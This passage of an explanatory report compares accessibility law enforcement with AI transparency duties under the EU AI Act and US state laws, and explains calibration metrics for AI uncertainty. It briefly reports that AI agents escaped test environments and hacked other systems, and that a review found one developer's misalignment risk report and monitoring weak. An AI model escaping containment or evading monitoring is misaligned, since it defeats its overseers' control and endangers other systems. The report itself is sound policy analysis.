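| On track to remove them within six more months | 26% |
| Made some progress | 21% |
| Little change | 23% |
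| More critical errors than before | 10% |

So a third of these sites stood still or got worse, even though their owners knew that the regulator was watching.

### How much the law caused

The British results are good evidence that a regulator's letter causes repairs, because hundreds of organisations fixed the listed faults in the months after receiving one, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a GDS survey of 276 monitored organisations, 71 percent said the report had prompted them to act, though organisations that ignored GDS probably didn't answer the survey either.

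The law's effect on sites that haven't been sent a letter is harder to measure. Nearly every British site GDS tested had failures on its first test, although the duty had applied to existing public websites since 2020. Those sites might have been even worse without the law, but researchers can't determine that from a trend.

Inal and Torkildsby (2025), in *Does the law make a difference?*, tested the websites of all Norwegian municipalities with WAVE in 2022, before the deadline for new rules; in 2023, just after it; and again a year later. Detected problems changed significantly and the outlook was positive, but most sites still had violations in 2024. The study is useful because it follows the same kind of website through a change in the law, though it doesn't by itself separate the law's effect from that of other changes in those years, such as better publishing software. Norway had also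 had accessibility rules since 2014, so the study measures the effect of adding stricter rules to existing ones.

A comparison group would help show how much of an improvement is due to the law. Suppose errors on municipal sites fall from 60 to 50 after a deadline, while errors on similar sites the law doesn't cover fall from 60 to 53. The law then accounts for about three of the ten errors, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. The Norwegian Authority for Universal Design of ICT found that websites built or bought after the 2014 rules scored better than older ones, but newer sites usually have newer software, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effect of age.

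Websites can become more accessible without a specific technical rule. Lyon (2024), in *Web Accessibility Research*, describes a study that found significant improvements in American higher education websites between 2012 and 2022, when the ADA imposed only general duties on them.

Regulators could produce better evidence at little cost. GDS put many of the organisations it planned to test in random order, so it could compare those that had already received a report with those still waiting for one. The American deadlines allow another comparison, because governments serving fewer than 50,000 people have an extra year to comply. Researchers could test the websites of towns just above and just below that threshold, before and after the first deadline. Some small towns will start complying early, so the comparison would probably understate the rule's effect.

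### What blind users encounter

Even a large fall in WCAG failures matters only if it makes websites easier to use. Power, Freire and colleagues reported a direct test of this in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012). They asked 32 blind people to do typical tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax, on 16 British and American websites. Ten people used each site with a screen reader, describing what they were doing and rating how serious each problem they ran into was.

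The participants met 1,383 problems. The researchers then checked whether a WCAG 2.0 criterion clearly addressed each problem and whether the page met it.

| Type of problem | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion clearly covered it | 49.6% | 686 |
| A criterion covered it, but the page didn't meet the criterion | 42.0% | 581 |
| The page met the criterion, but the user still had the problem | 8.4% | 116 |

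WCAG therefore covered 50.4 percent of the problems. According to the results section, websites had used W3C's recommended techniques without solving the problem in 16.7 percent of these covered cases (8.4 / 50.4). The paper's abstract incorrectly gives this figure as a percentage "of websites."

Unclear links were the most common problem that remained when a page met the relevant criterion. In 117 cases, participants couldn't tell where a link led, and in 41 of those the page met WCAG's criterion on link purpose. A page can also meet the Level A criterion for video with a written description of what happens on screen, but participants wanted a spoken description that played along with the video.

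Many of the problems that WCAG didn't cover concerned where information was. In 88 cases, participants followed a sensible link but didn't find the information they expected, and in 99 cases they found information somewhere they hadn't expected. For instance, one museum's page about an object didn't list the room it was in.

One objection is that these are ordinary usability faults. Sighted visitors also want to know which room to go to, and a disability standard can't be responsible for every badly organised website. Power and colleagues reply that accessibility means being able to use the web, that WCAG already includes some usability requirements, such as identifying errors in forms, and that earlier research found that blind users rated the problems they shared with sighted users as more severe than sighted users did. The last point is the strongest, because a sighted visitor can glance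 over a page and leave, while a blind visitor may have to listen to much of it first. But it would be hard to write "information is where users expect it" as a pass-or-fail criterion, so user testing may suit this part of the problem better than a legal standard.

More worryingly for regulators, the study also found no significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. This is weaker evidence against WCAG than it sounds, because the researchers could find very few conforming sites. They counted seven, including three that had broken a single criterion once. In the paper's site-by-site figures, those seven averaged 59 problems and the other nine averaged 108. With so few sites, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference.

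Those averages don't prove that conformance helped either, because the non-conforming sites included Ticketmaster and Ford, which are probably more complicated than the conforming site of a small law practice. The correlation between the number of criteria a site violated and the number of problems per user is a better sign. Leaving out Ticketmaster, it was 0.54, so differences in the number of violated criteria account for about 29 percent of the variation in problems per user (0.54²).

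Earlier user studies, which Power and colleagues summarise, also found that the guidelines missed many of the problems users had. In a 2004 investigation, Britain's Disability Rights Commission had disabled people try 913 tasks on 100 websites, and WCAG 1.0 did not cover 45 percent of the problems they reported. A smaller study, with seven users and two websites, found that the guidelines covered only 27 percent of problems.

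The exact percentages may be different now, because participants in the 2012 study used Windows XP and WCAG has since gained criteria on things like passwords and repeated questions. The Dutch regulator's test of web shops is much more recent, but it doesn't show how many of the failed orders would have succeeded if the shops had met WCAG.

Some barriers are still easy to overlook in an audit. In a comment on WebAIM's article about the 2026 results, a volunteer who builds tools for disabled computer users complains that cookie consent pop-ups force people who need 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button to do so on almost every new website. Yet pages using OneTrust, a common consent tool, averaged 36.8 errors in WebAIM's 2025 survey, well below the overall average.

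### Why the same mistakes persist

Growing pages are part of the explanation. The average home page had 61 percent more elements in 2025 than in 2019. Between 2021 and 2025, errors fell from about 5.8 to 4.1 per 100 elements, but the average page grew from 887 elements to 1,257, which cancelled out the improvement. WebAIM warns against relying on this ratio, because developers can lower it by adding invisible layout code. Still, the figures are consistent with developers getting somewhat better at avoiding errors while building larger pages.

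Some of the added code is ARIA, a set of labels that tell screen readers what the parts of a page do. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. Complicated pages need more ARIA, so this difference doesn't show that ARIA does harm. More direct evidence comes from WebAIM's finding that 35 percent of ARIA menus introduced barriers because developers had left out necessary code or keyboard functions.

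The evidence on third-party code is mostly correlational. Pages with Google's AdSense averaged 65.5 errors and pages with the Criteo advertising network 80.7, but pages with LinkedIn's advertising system averaged only 42.8. Advertisements may introduce errors, or sites that depend on advertising may be carelessly built in other ways. The British monitoring adds some evidence that outside suppliers slow down repairs, as the anonymous manager found.

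Error counts differ even more between authoring tools, the software people use to build websites. In 2025, pages built with Webflow averaged 28.4 errors, those built with WordPress 50.0 and those built with 1C-Bitrix 97.0. Better default settings may explain some of this difference, since site owners who never think about contrast usually keep the template's colours. But 1C-Bitrix is a Russian product, and Russian-language pages averaged 84.6 errors across all authoring tools. A fair test would compare the same websites before and after a tool changed its defaults.

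Weak detection is a better-supported explanation. Many British organisations fixed their faults after being told about them, so neither technical difficulty nor cost can have been the only obstacle. In the GDS survey, 53 percent of organisations named awareness of the regulations as a barrier and 45 percent named training. Göbbels and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research as well as the Dutch data, also cite a lack of awareness, along with a shortage of skilled developers and the absence of sanctions.

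Cost matters more for some repairs than others. Of the surveyed organisations, 53 percent named funding as a barrier, the same share that named awareness. At the end of monitoring, organisations claimed that some repairs would be a disproportionate burden for 17 percent of the websites in quick tests and 57 percent of the apps. GDS suggests that an app that doesn't work with a keyboard or works in only one screen orientation may need a partial rewrite, whereas changing a text colour takes minutes. Some of the burden claims are doubtful because organisations made them without first carrying out the required assessment.

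AI-generated code is the least certain explanation. According to *The WebAIM report says accessibility is getting worse*, WebAIM seems to think that people who let AI write their websites are contributing to the 2026 rise. This is plausible, because someone who can't read the code won't notice a missing label. But errors per page fell by 10 percent between 2024 and 2025, when AI coding tools were also spreading, so the timing is weak evidence. AI could reduce errors if developers told it to test and repair its own pages. Researchers could settle much of this by giving people and AI systems the same website to build, with and without an instruction to meet WCAG, and having disabled users test the results.

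## What AI transparency laws require and how far they can be checked

AI companies in Europe and parts of the United States are now legally required to disclose information about their systems, but few of these requirements are as definite as a WCAG criterion. The most detailed are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and models, and deployers, which use them at work. If a council buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so this software has to meet stricter requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

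California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for the largest developers of the most capable models. They deal mainly with catastrophic risk, which California's SB 53 defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The last column of this table is an estimate based on the wording of each duty, not on an experiment like those on WCAG.

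| Duty | What the company discloses | To whom and how | Who checks | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk system's purpose, limits, accuracy and oversight measures | Deployers, in the instructions for use | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | On whether each item is there, but less on whether it is clear enough |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy levels and the metrics used | Deployers, in the same instructions | The same | On whether there is a figure, but not on whether the level is "appropriate" |
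| AI Act, Article 50 (notices) | That someone is dealing with AI, or that content is a deepfake | The people affected, clearly and at first contact | Mainly national authorities | Usually |
| AI Act, Article 50 (marking) | That a machine generated the content | Anyone with a suitable detector, in machine-readable form | Mainly national authorities | Only if they run the same tests |
| AI Act, Article 53 (documentation) | How the developer trained and tested a general-purpose model | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | The Commission | On whether each item is there |
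| AI Act, Article 53 (summary) | The content used for training | The public, on a Commission template | The Commission | On the form, but on its truth only with access to the data |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The public, on a website; incidents go to the state's emergency office | The attorney general | On publication, but less on whether the company followed a vague framework |
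| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety framework and serious incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | State officials | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same | Independent auditors as well, from 2028 | It depends on how specific the framework is |

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that governments' transparency requirements for AI were often imprecise. That is still true of the parts that matter most to users.

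### The duties that are hardest to check

A chatbot's notice that it is AI is the easiest disclosure to check, because a tester only has to open the chat window. Providers can leave the notice out if this is already obvious to the user. Testers might disagree about whether it is obvious for a chatbot called Emma with a photograph of a woman, but few cases are that unclear. The notice must also meet any accessibility requirements that apply, so a provider can't put it in a picture without a text alternative.

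Article 13 is harder to check because it combines a list of required items with a general aim. An auditor can check that the provider's name, the system's purpose and the other listed items are there. But the system must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Suppose the recruitment software scores applicants out of 100, and the instructions describe 70 as a "strong match". One auditor may accept this, while another may object that a personnel officer still can't tell whether an applicant with 70 is much better than one with 65. WCAG's phrase "equivalent purpose" causes similar disputes, but a tester can at least compare the text with the picture.

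Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to state the system's accuracy. Recruitment software has no obvious right answer to measure against, since nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The provider might count how often the software's choices match those of past recruiters and call that accuracy, even if those recruiters were biased. In *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, tairc makes the same point about scores for "factual accuracy", which can measure individual claims, whole responses or agreement with a reference answer.

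Two auditors can also get different figures from the same metric. Suppose the software is right about 95 percent of conventional CVs and 70 percent of unusual ones, such as those with long career breaks. The result then depends on the mix:

- With 90 percent conventional CVs, accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent.
- With 60 percent conventional CVs, it is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85 percent.

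Both figures are correct. The provider will prefer the first, but a council that attracts many applicants returning to work will get a result closer to the second.

The marking duty in Article 50 covers images, sound, video and text that AI generates. The marks must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same image if one checks the original and the other crops and compresses it first, because the mark may not survive those edits. A fixed list of edits that a mark must survive would let them reach the same verdict.

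The public summary of training content is more clearly specified. The Commission's template asks larger developers to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they collected content from, ranked by the amount collected. Anyone can check that the list exists, but only someone with access to the training data can check that it is complete. Accessibility statements raise the same problem, except that an outsider can check a council's statement by testing its website.

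The American state laws leave even more to the companies. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, so it writes the criteria for judging its own conduct. The attorney general can prove a violation if the developer promised to run a named test on every model and delay release above a stated score, but hardly anything would violate a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations". The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but vague statements are rarely false.

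Incident reports are easier to check because they have deadlines. California allows 15 days for most incidents, and New York will allow 72 hours. Investigators can check whether a company reported on time, provided they agree on when it knew enough for the deadline period to begin.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers under SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to do so. Auditors can look at internal records that the public never sees, which makes false claims riskier. But an audit of whether a company follows its own framework can't show whether the company is safer than a rival with a stricter framework, and it gives the company another reason to promise little.

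Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier case in which social media platforms chose which statistics to publish in their transparency reports and how to calculate them, so readers couldn't compare one platform with another. The EU's Digital Services Act then required specific figures. X, for example, had to report the number of content moderators by primary language. It had more than 2,000 for English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. A general duty to describe its approach to moderation would probably not have produced those numbers.

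### Accuracy figures without a margin of error

None of these duties requires a company to state how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Article 15 comes closest, because a declared accuracy of 92 percent implies that about 8 percent of outputs are wrong. Article 13 also requires the instructions to mention known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. A provider could comply by writing that the recruitment software does worse on CVs with career breaks, without saying how much worse.

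The provider also doesn't have to give a margin of error for its test. If it tested 200 CVs, it could leave the margin of four points either way out of the instructions. It doesn't have to show calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, either. The mushroom app probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so its developer wouldn't even have to declare an average.

According to tairc, a reader who sees "87 percent" still needs to know how many examples the developer tested, how it chose them, what counted as success, whether it repeated the test, and how uncertain the estimate is. Two auditors could easily agree on whether a report contained those details, so it is odd that the Act requires an "appropriate" accuracy level but doesn't explicitly require the details.

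The state laws have a similar gap. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but it can describe a risk as "low" without giving a probability or a range.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Articles 13 and 15 don't bind anyone yet, because a 2026 EU regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

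| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 50, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

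The EU postponed the AI Act's duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for the regulated products. One official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The EU had let the European Accessibility Act take effect without a cited standard, which left Denmark waiting to enforce it. Postponing the duties is more honest about the state of preparation and treats companies in every country alike. But it also delays the duty for providers that already know their product's accuracy and could state it now.

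Enforcement of the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Since then the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models matters most for transparency, because it lets the Commission check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour instead of relying on the company's own reports.

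The Commission's first public targets are two large companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so the Commission is acting at least partly on their own admissions. As with accessibility reports in Germany, investigating only companies that admit failures could lead others to disclose less.

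### One standard cited, the others in draft

Under the AI Act, as under the accessibility directives, companies that meet a cited harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects for these standards, including logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

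| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 and cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October. It was still the only AI Act standard cited at that point. The standard covers the provider's management system. Its draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists staff competence, data management, documentation and serious-incident reporting in its contents. An auditor can check that a provider has a procedure for writing instructions and keeps records of following it, but this creates no presumption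 that the instructions are clear enough for Article 13. Assertions in the WCAG 3 draft have the same limit.

The Commission had considered and rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it explained that "risk" means fundamentally different things in the standard and the Act. Broadly, the ISO standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

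In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, listed the transparency and human oversight standards as one draft. By July they were separate parts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The transparency part covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Because the same standard has to work for both recruitment software and a medical scanner, it is hard to specify what a clear explanation must contain.

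CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the logging draft in the same series, requires a system to have the technical capability to record events automatically throughout its life (clause 5.2.1). An auditor can test part of this by running the system and looking at the log. Under clause 5.2.2, the provider decides how much traceability is appropriate to the system's "intended purpose", but if a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause.

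In the council's case, auditors would have to decide whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible. They might disagree, since the applicant can apply elsewhere but can't get that job back. Their answer would determine how long the provider has to keep evidence that a rejected applicant might need in court. A fixed minimum retention period for recruitment software would avoid this disagreement.

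Under the checklist the Commission uses to review drafts, tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. This is close to W3C's rule that success criteria must be testable. Requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 is an unusual first success by that measure because it addresses the company. It had to, since Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main complaints was about the level of detail in the technical requirements.

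CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took a little over four months to go from its approval vote to its citation. If the Commission takes as long after publication to cite the logging standard, providers will then have about two months before the duties for recruitment software begin. They can start work from the draft, but its requirements may change.

Standards for measuring accuracy were also unfinished in July 2026, including an international one for language systems and a European one for computer vision. Without them, each provider can choose its own metric. Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, because the Commission hasn't yet requested any. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

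### Closed meetings and paid documents

Outsiders can follow W3C's argument about the 80 percent figure because its mailing lists are public. JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI standards, works mostly in private. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that all of JTC 21's current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

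In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and that the public should know who was writing rules with legal effects on fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

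The Commission gave several answers in its reply, which European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates to 12 February 2026:

- It doesn't know the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one, and participants agree not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation.
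- Writing technical standards requires industry expertise, and companies will be their main users.
- Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a 2025 questionnaire.
- Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.
- A draft isn't law, and publishing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

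The questionnaire is weak evidence because it counts independents alongside academics and charities. An independent consultant may be working for a technology company, which is what the complainant wanted to find out. A count of experts also doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission's first answer strengthens the complaint, because the Commission can't rule out an imbalance it has no way to measure.

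To speed up the work, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to ask a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the bodies will skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This weakens the argument that relies on the public enquiry, because a consumer group could identify a real fault and still see it in the published standard. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that every draft would still go to its working group and to public enquiry. They were under real pressure to finish, because companies need the standards in order to prepare.

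The case ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

Price is another barrier. WCAG is free, but DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft standard on logging from €90.50 and the one on human oversight from €105.20 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). These prices matter little to a provider but might matter to a rejected applicant. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that the ruling applies to standards cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286, but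 not to drafts.

Standards can be published for free. DIN's 78-page specification *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) is free to download, but the EU hasn't cited it in the Official Journal.

### What developers disclose without fixed duties

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power they used for training. The first edition, in 2023, gave ten developers an average of 37. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. That year, developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power used for training, and how people use the models after release.

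The three editions aren't directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and many released information to do so. In 2025 they added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* nevertheless concludes that the earlier progress has deteriorated.

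Newcomers alone probably don't explain the fall. If ten companies had kept an average of 58 and three new ones had each scored 14, the lowest score that year, the average would have been (10 × 58 + 3 × 14) / 13, or about 48. Harder indicators may account for some of the remaining eight points of the fall. The researchers could separate the two effects by publishing an average for the same companies on the indicators that didn't change.

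IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM disclosed nearly everything on the list and stayed in business, so technical difficulty can't be the main reason other companies disclose less.

A high score doesn't mean that the information is correct or useful. tairc points out that a 90-page PDF can disclose more than a short web page but be less useful to a screen reader user. Templates don't guarantee that developers will provide the information either. A 2024 analysis of 32,111 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, found that developers were least likely to complete the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Users would look in the first two to find out how likely a model is to make errors.

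### New York City's missing audits

New York City has a narrower requirement with a fixed calculation. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing its selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

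Two auditors with the same data will get the same ratio, so this part of the law is as testable as WCAG's contrast criterion. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.2 can comply by publishing the number, though it may still be sued under other discrimination laws.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer with no published audit might not be using a tool at all, might give its tool slightly less weight than an interview, or might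 be ignoring the law.

The city agency responsible for enforcement didn't find out either. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 percent didn't reach the right department.

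Applicants had little chance to complain, because someone who never receives a notice doesn't know that software rejected them. A blind customer, by contrast, knows when a checkout page doesn't work. Enforcement through complaints suits failures that people can notice, so an AI disclosure law that relies on it will mostly miss the companies that disclose nothing. The city could have fixed much of this problem by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, so that publishing neither would be a clear violation.

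### A risk report judged by experts

Some disclosures can't be expressed as a ratio. In a published risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October.

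METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A pass-or-fail check of Anthropic's conclusion would have missed this. A risk that is low only because a model is weak may not stay low in a more capable successor.

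Expert review has the opposite weakness to the hiring audits. METR could examine the quality of an argument that no formula covers, but "low" and "far from adequate" have no fixed thresholds. Another group of competent experts could read the same evidence and call the report adequate, and Anthropic couldn't prove them right or wrong. WCAG testers often disagree even when they have a written criterion to apply.

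The verdict also depended on access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who saw only the public version could have reached a more favourable view without making a mistake.

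## How an AI system's uncertainty can be measured and reported

Experts can disagree about whether a catastrophic risk is "low" partly because nobody has a long record of catastrophes to count. Uncertainty is easier to measure for everyday AI tasks, because a tester can check hundreds of answers and count the mistakes. But a law requiring developers to report uncertainty would have to specify which kind. For the mushroom app, "uncertainty" could mean any of these figures.

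| What the rule asks for | What the developer reports | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a single answer | "80 percent sure that this is a chanterelle" | The system, each time it answers |
| Error rate on a defined task | "Wrong on 8 percent of phone photographs of 50 common species" | A test on photographs that experts have identified |
| Statistical error of that rate | "Give or take 4 points" | A calculation from the number of photographs tested |

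Someone using an app to identify a mushroom needs the app's confidence figure for that mushroom, which may be much harder to identify than the average one. A shop deciding whether to sell the app needs its error rate and the statistical error in that rate. Without the statistical error, the shop can't tell whether a rival app with a 6 percent error rate is really better.

An error rate means little until the developer defines the task and what counts as an error. Suppose a developer tests a mushroom identification app on 200 photographs, 20 of which show poisonous species. If the app calls five of the poisonous mushrooms edible and makes 11 mistakes on the other photographs, its overall error rate is 8 percent, but its error rate on poisonous mushrooms is 25 percent.

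The photographs also have to be new to the system, or the test may measure memory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary programme that addresses this problem. According to Defense One (2026), its AI Technology Evaluation supplies blind test data, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

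The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model that accepts text. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure may partly reflect how the tester worded the request.

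Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Longer answers are harder to score because the same fact can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Companies often withhold token probabilities from outsiders, so an independent auditor may not be able to use this method.

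A tester without that access can ask the same question ten times. If seven of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 70 percent. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. "I don't know" gives less information than a percentage but is harder to misread. The developer then has to report both how many questions the system answered and its error rate on them, because any system can look accurate by declining all the difficult questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess with 25 percent confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused the hardest questions look better than they were.

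These methods can produce different figures for the same answer. A developer that tests token probabilities but shows users a stated percentage hasn't tested the percentage that users see.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. Testers can't check this from one answer, so they collect many and compare the confidence stated with the share that were correct.

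Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps:

1. Sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence.
2. In each bin, find the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers.

The Brier score is calculated without bins. The tester records 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracts that number from the stated confidence, squares the result and averages the squares over all answers. A perfect score is 0, and a system that always states 50 percent scores 0.25.

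Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 400 with 90 percent confidence and 600 with 50 percent.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 340 (85%) | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 340 × 0.1² + 60 × 0.9² = 52 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 600 × 0.5² = 150 |

The ECE is 0.02 and the Brier score is (52 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.202. A second system that gives the same answers but assigns every answer 64 percent confidence has an ECE of 0, because 640 of the 1,000 answers are right. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.64 × 0.36² + 0.36 × 0.64², or 0.230.

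Only the first system's users can tell that 400 of the answers are much more likely to be correct than the rest. A rule based on ECE alone would reward the developer for removing that information, just as a county can meet the criterion on text alternatives by deleting its poster. The Brier score improves when a system separates good answers from doubtful ones. Here the separation lowers the score by 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.64)² + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.64)² = 0.0294, and the overconfidence at 90 percent raises it by only 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001.

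The Brier score also rewards honest confidence figures. If the first system stated 85 percent for its 400 safer answers, which is the share it got right, the average score on them would improve from 0.130 to 0.1275. Stating any other single figure for those answers would give a worse score.

The Brier score's weakness is that it depends on how hard the questions are. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25, so a regulator can compare scores only if they come from the same set of questions. It helps to also report the score a system would get by always stating the average, which is 0.230 in this example.

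Another flaw of ECE is that its value depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose a system gives half its answers at 70 percent confidence and half at 80 percent, and is right on 80 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10. If one bin covers both, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. A rule that used ECE would therefore have to fix the bins in advance.

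*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately measures discrimination, the chance that a system stated higher confidence for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. If ties count as half, the system with two confidence levels scores 0.68, and the one that always states 64 percent scores 0.5, no better than chance.

### Why a rule needs a sample size

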